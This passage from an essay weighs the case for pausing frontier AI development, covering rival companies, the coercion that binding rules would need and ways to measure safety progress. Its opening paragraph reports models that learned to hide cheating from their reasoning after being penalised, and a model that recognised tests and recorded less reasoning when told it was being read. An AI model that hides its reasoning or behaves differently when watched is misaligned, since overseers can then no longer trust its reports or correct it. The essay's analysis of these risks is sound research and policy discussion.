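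Penalising a model for a fault can also teach it to hide the fault. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model in 2025 for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Christiano and Wiblin said in 2026 that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised tests about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

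It is therefore reasonable to expect developers to find and fix many faults in current systems through use. That is little reason for confidence about much more capable systems, which may behave differently outside a test. But the same evidence also weakens the case for an early pause, because a year spent on today's models will not help much if the lessons do not carry over to later ones. It gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect this problem, and to anyone who would save most of the delay for later models.

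### Wasted pauses, rivals and coercion

A pause can also fail if nobody uses it well. Astra proved so good at hacking that OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. Rodriguez reports that the testers then told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause may have improved security, but it did not establish whether Astra was safe, which was the most important question.

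Rivals may exploit a pause too. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, around the time Anthropic's delay began. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. These are good reasons to prefer rules that bind every company, and they are strongest against a long pause by a single company.

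But rules for everyone require coercion. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Le Pogam also fears that large companies would write the rules to keep out small ones. Leicht warns in *Locked Down* that governments that restrict AI for security reasons could end up concentrating it in the hands of intelligence agencies or political appointees.

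The proposals differ greatly in how much coercion they require. A waiting period would restrict a few very large companies, and inspectors could check which models those companies use for research. A ban would have to reach much further, because people need fewer chips to build the same system as algorithms improve. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers or suppress the research itself. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because they think the alternative is extinction, but someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably fear the ban more than the AI.

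Amodei wants a well-defined legal process for blocking dangerous models, to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects officials will still have to make disputed judgements, because the science of measuring AI risk is immature, but prefers that to letting companies judge themselves. Courts and a fixed expiry date could limit abuse, although rivals would know from the expiry date how long they had to wait.

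### What would show that delay works

The most useful evidence would be a measured rate of safety progress. An independent team could spend the same number of hours looking for dangerous behaviour in two models of similar ability, one trained with current safety methods and one with those of a year earlier. The team would need new tests each time, since companies can train a model to pass old ones, and would have to check whether the models recognised the tests.

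If failures in tests are a fair guide to the danger, halving the number of serious failures every eight months would match the rate Gan assumes for ordinary levels of safety research. If halving took more than about 14 months, no policy in his model could keep danger below the ceiling and still meet the deadline. Failures that kept returning with each more capable model would be a worse sign, because they would suggest that earlier safety work was not carrying over to new models.

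Researchers could also write down how they expect a new model to behave in unfamiliar situations, then test those predictions. Better predictions from year to year would show growing understanding, which a low failure rate alone does not. To find out whether extra time helps, a company could give one of two similar small models three more months of alignment work and have outsiders compare them.

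The companies already have much of the necessary data. According to Infobae, Christiano says three METR researchers spent weeks examining Anthropic's private figures on the speed of AI progress but could not publish them. Embedded evaluators could collect and publish similar figures on safety if their agreements allowed it. Anthropic could start with its own delay by having evaluators test its safety methods as they stood in November and in January.
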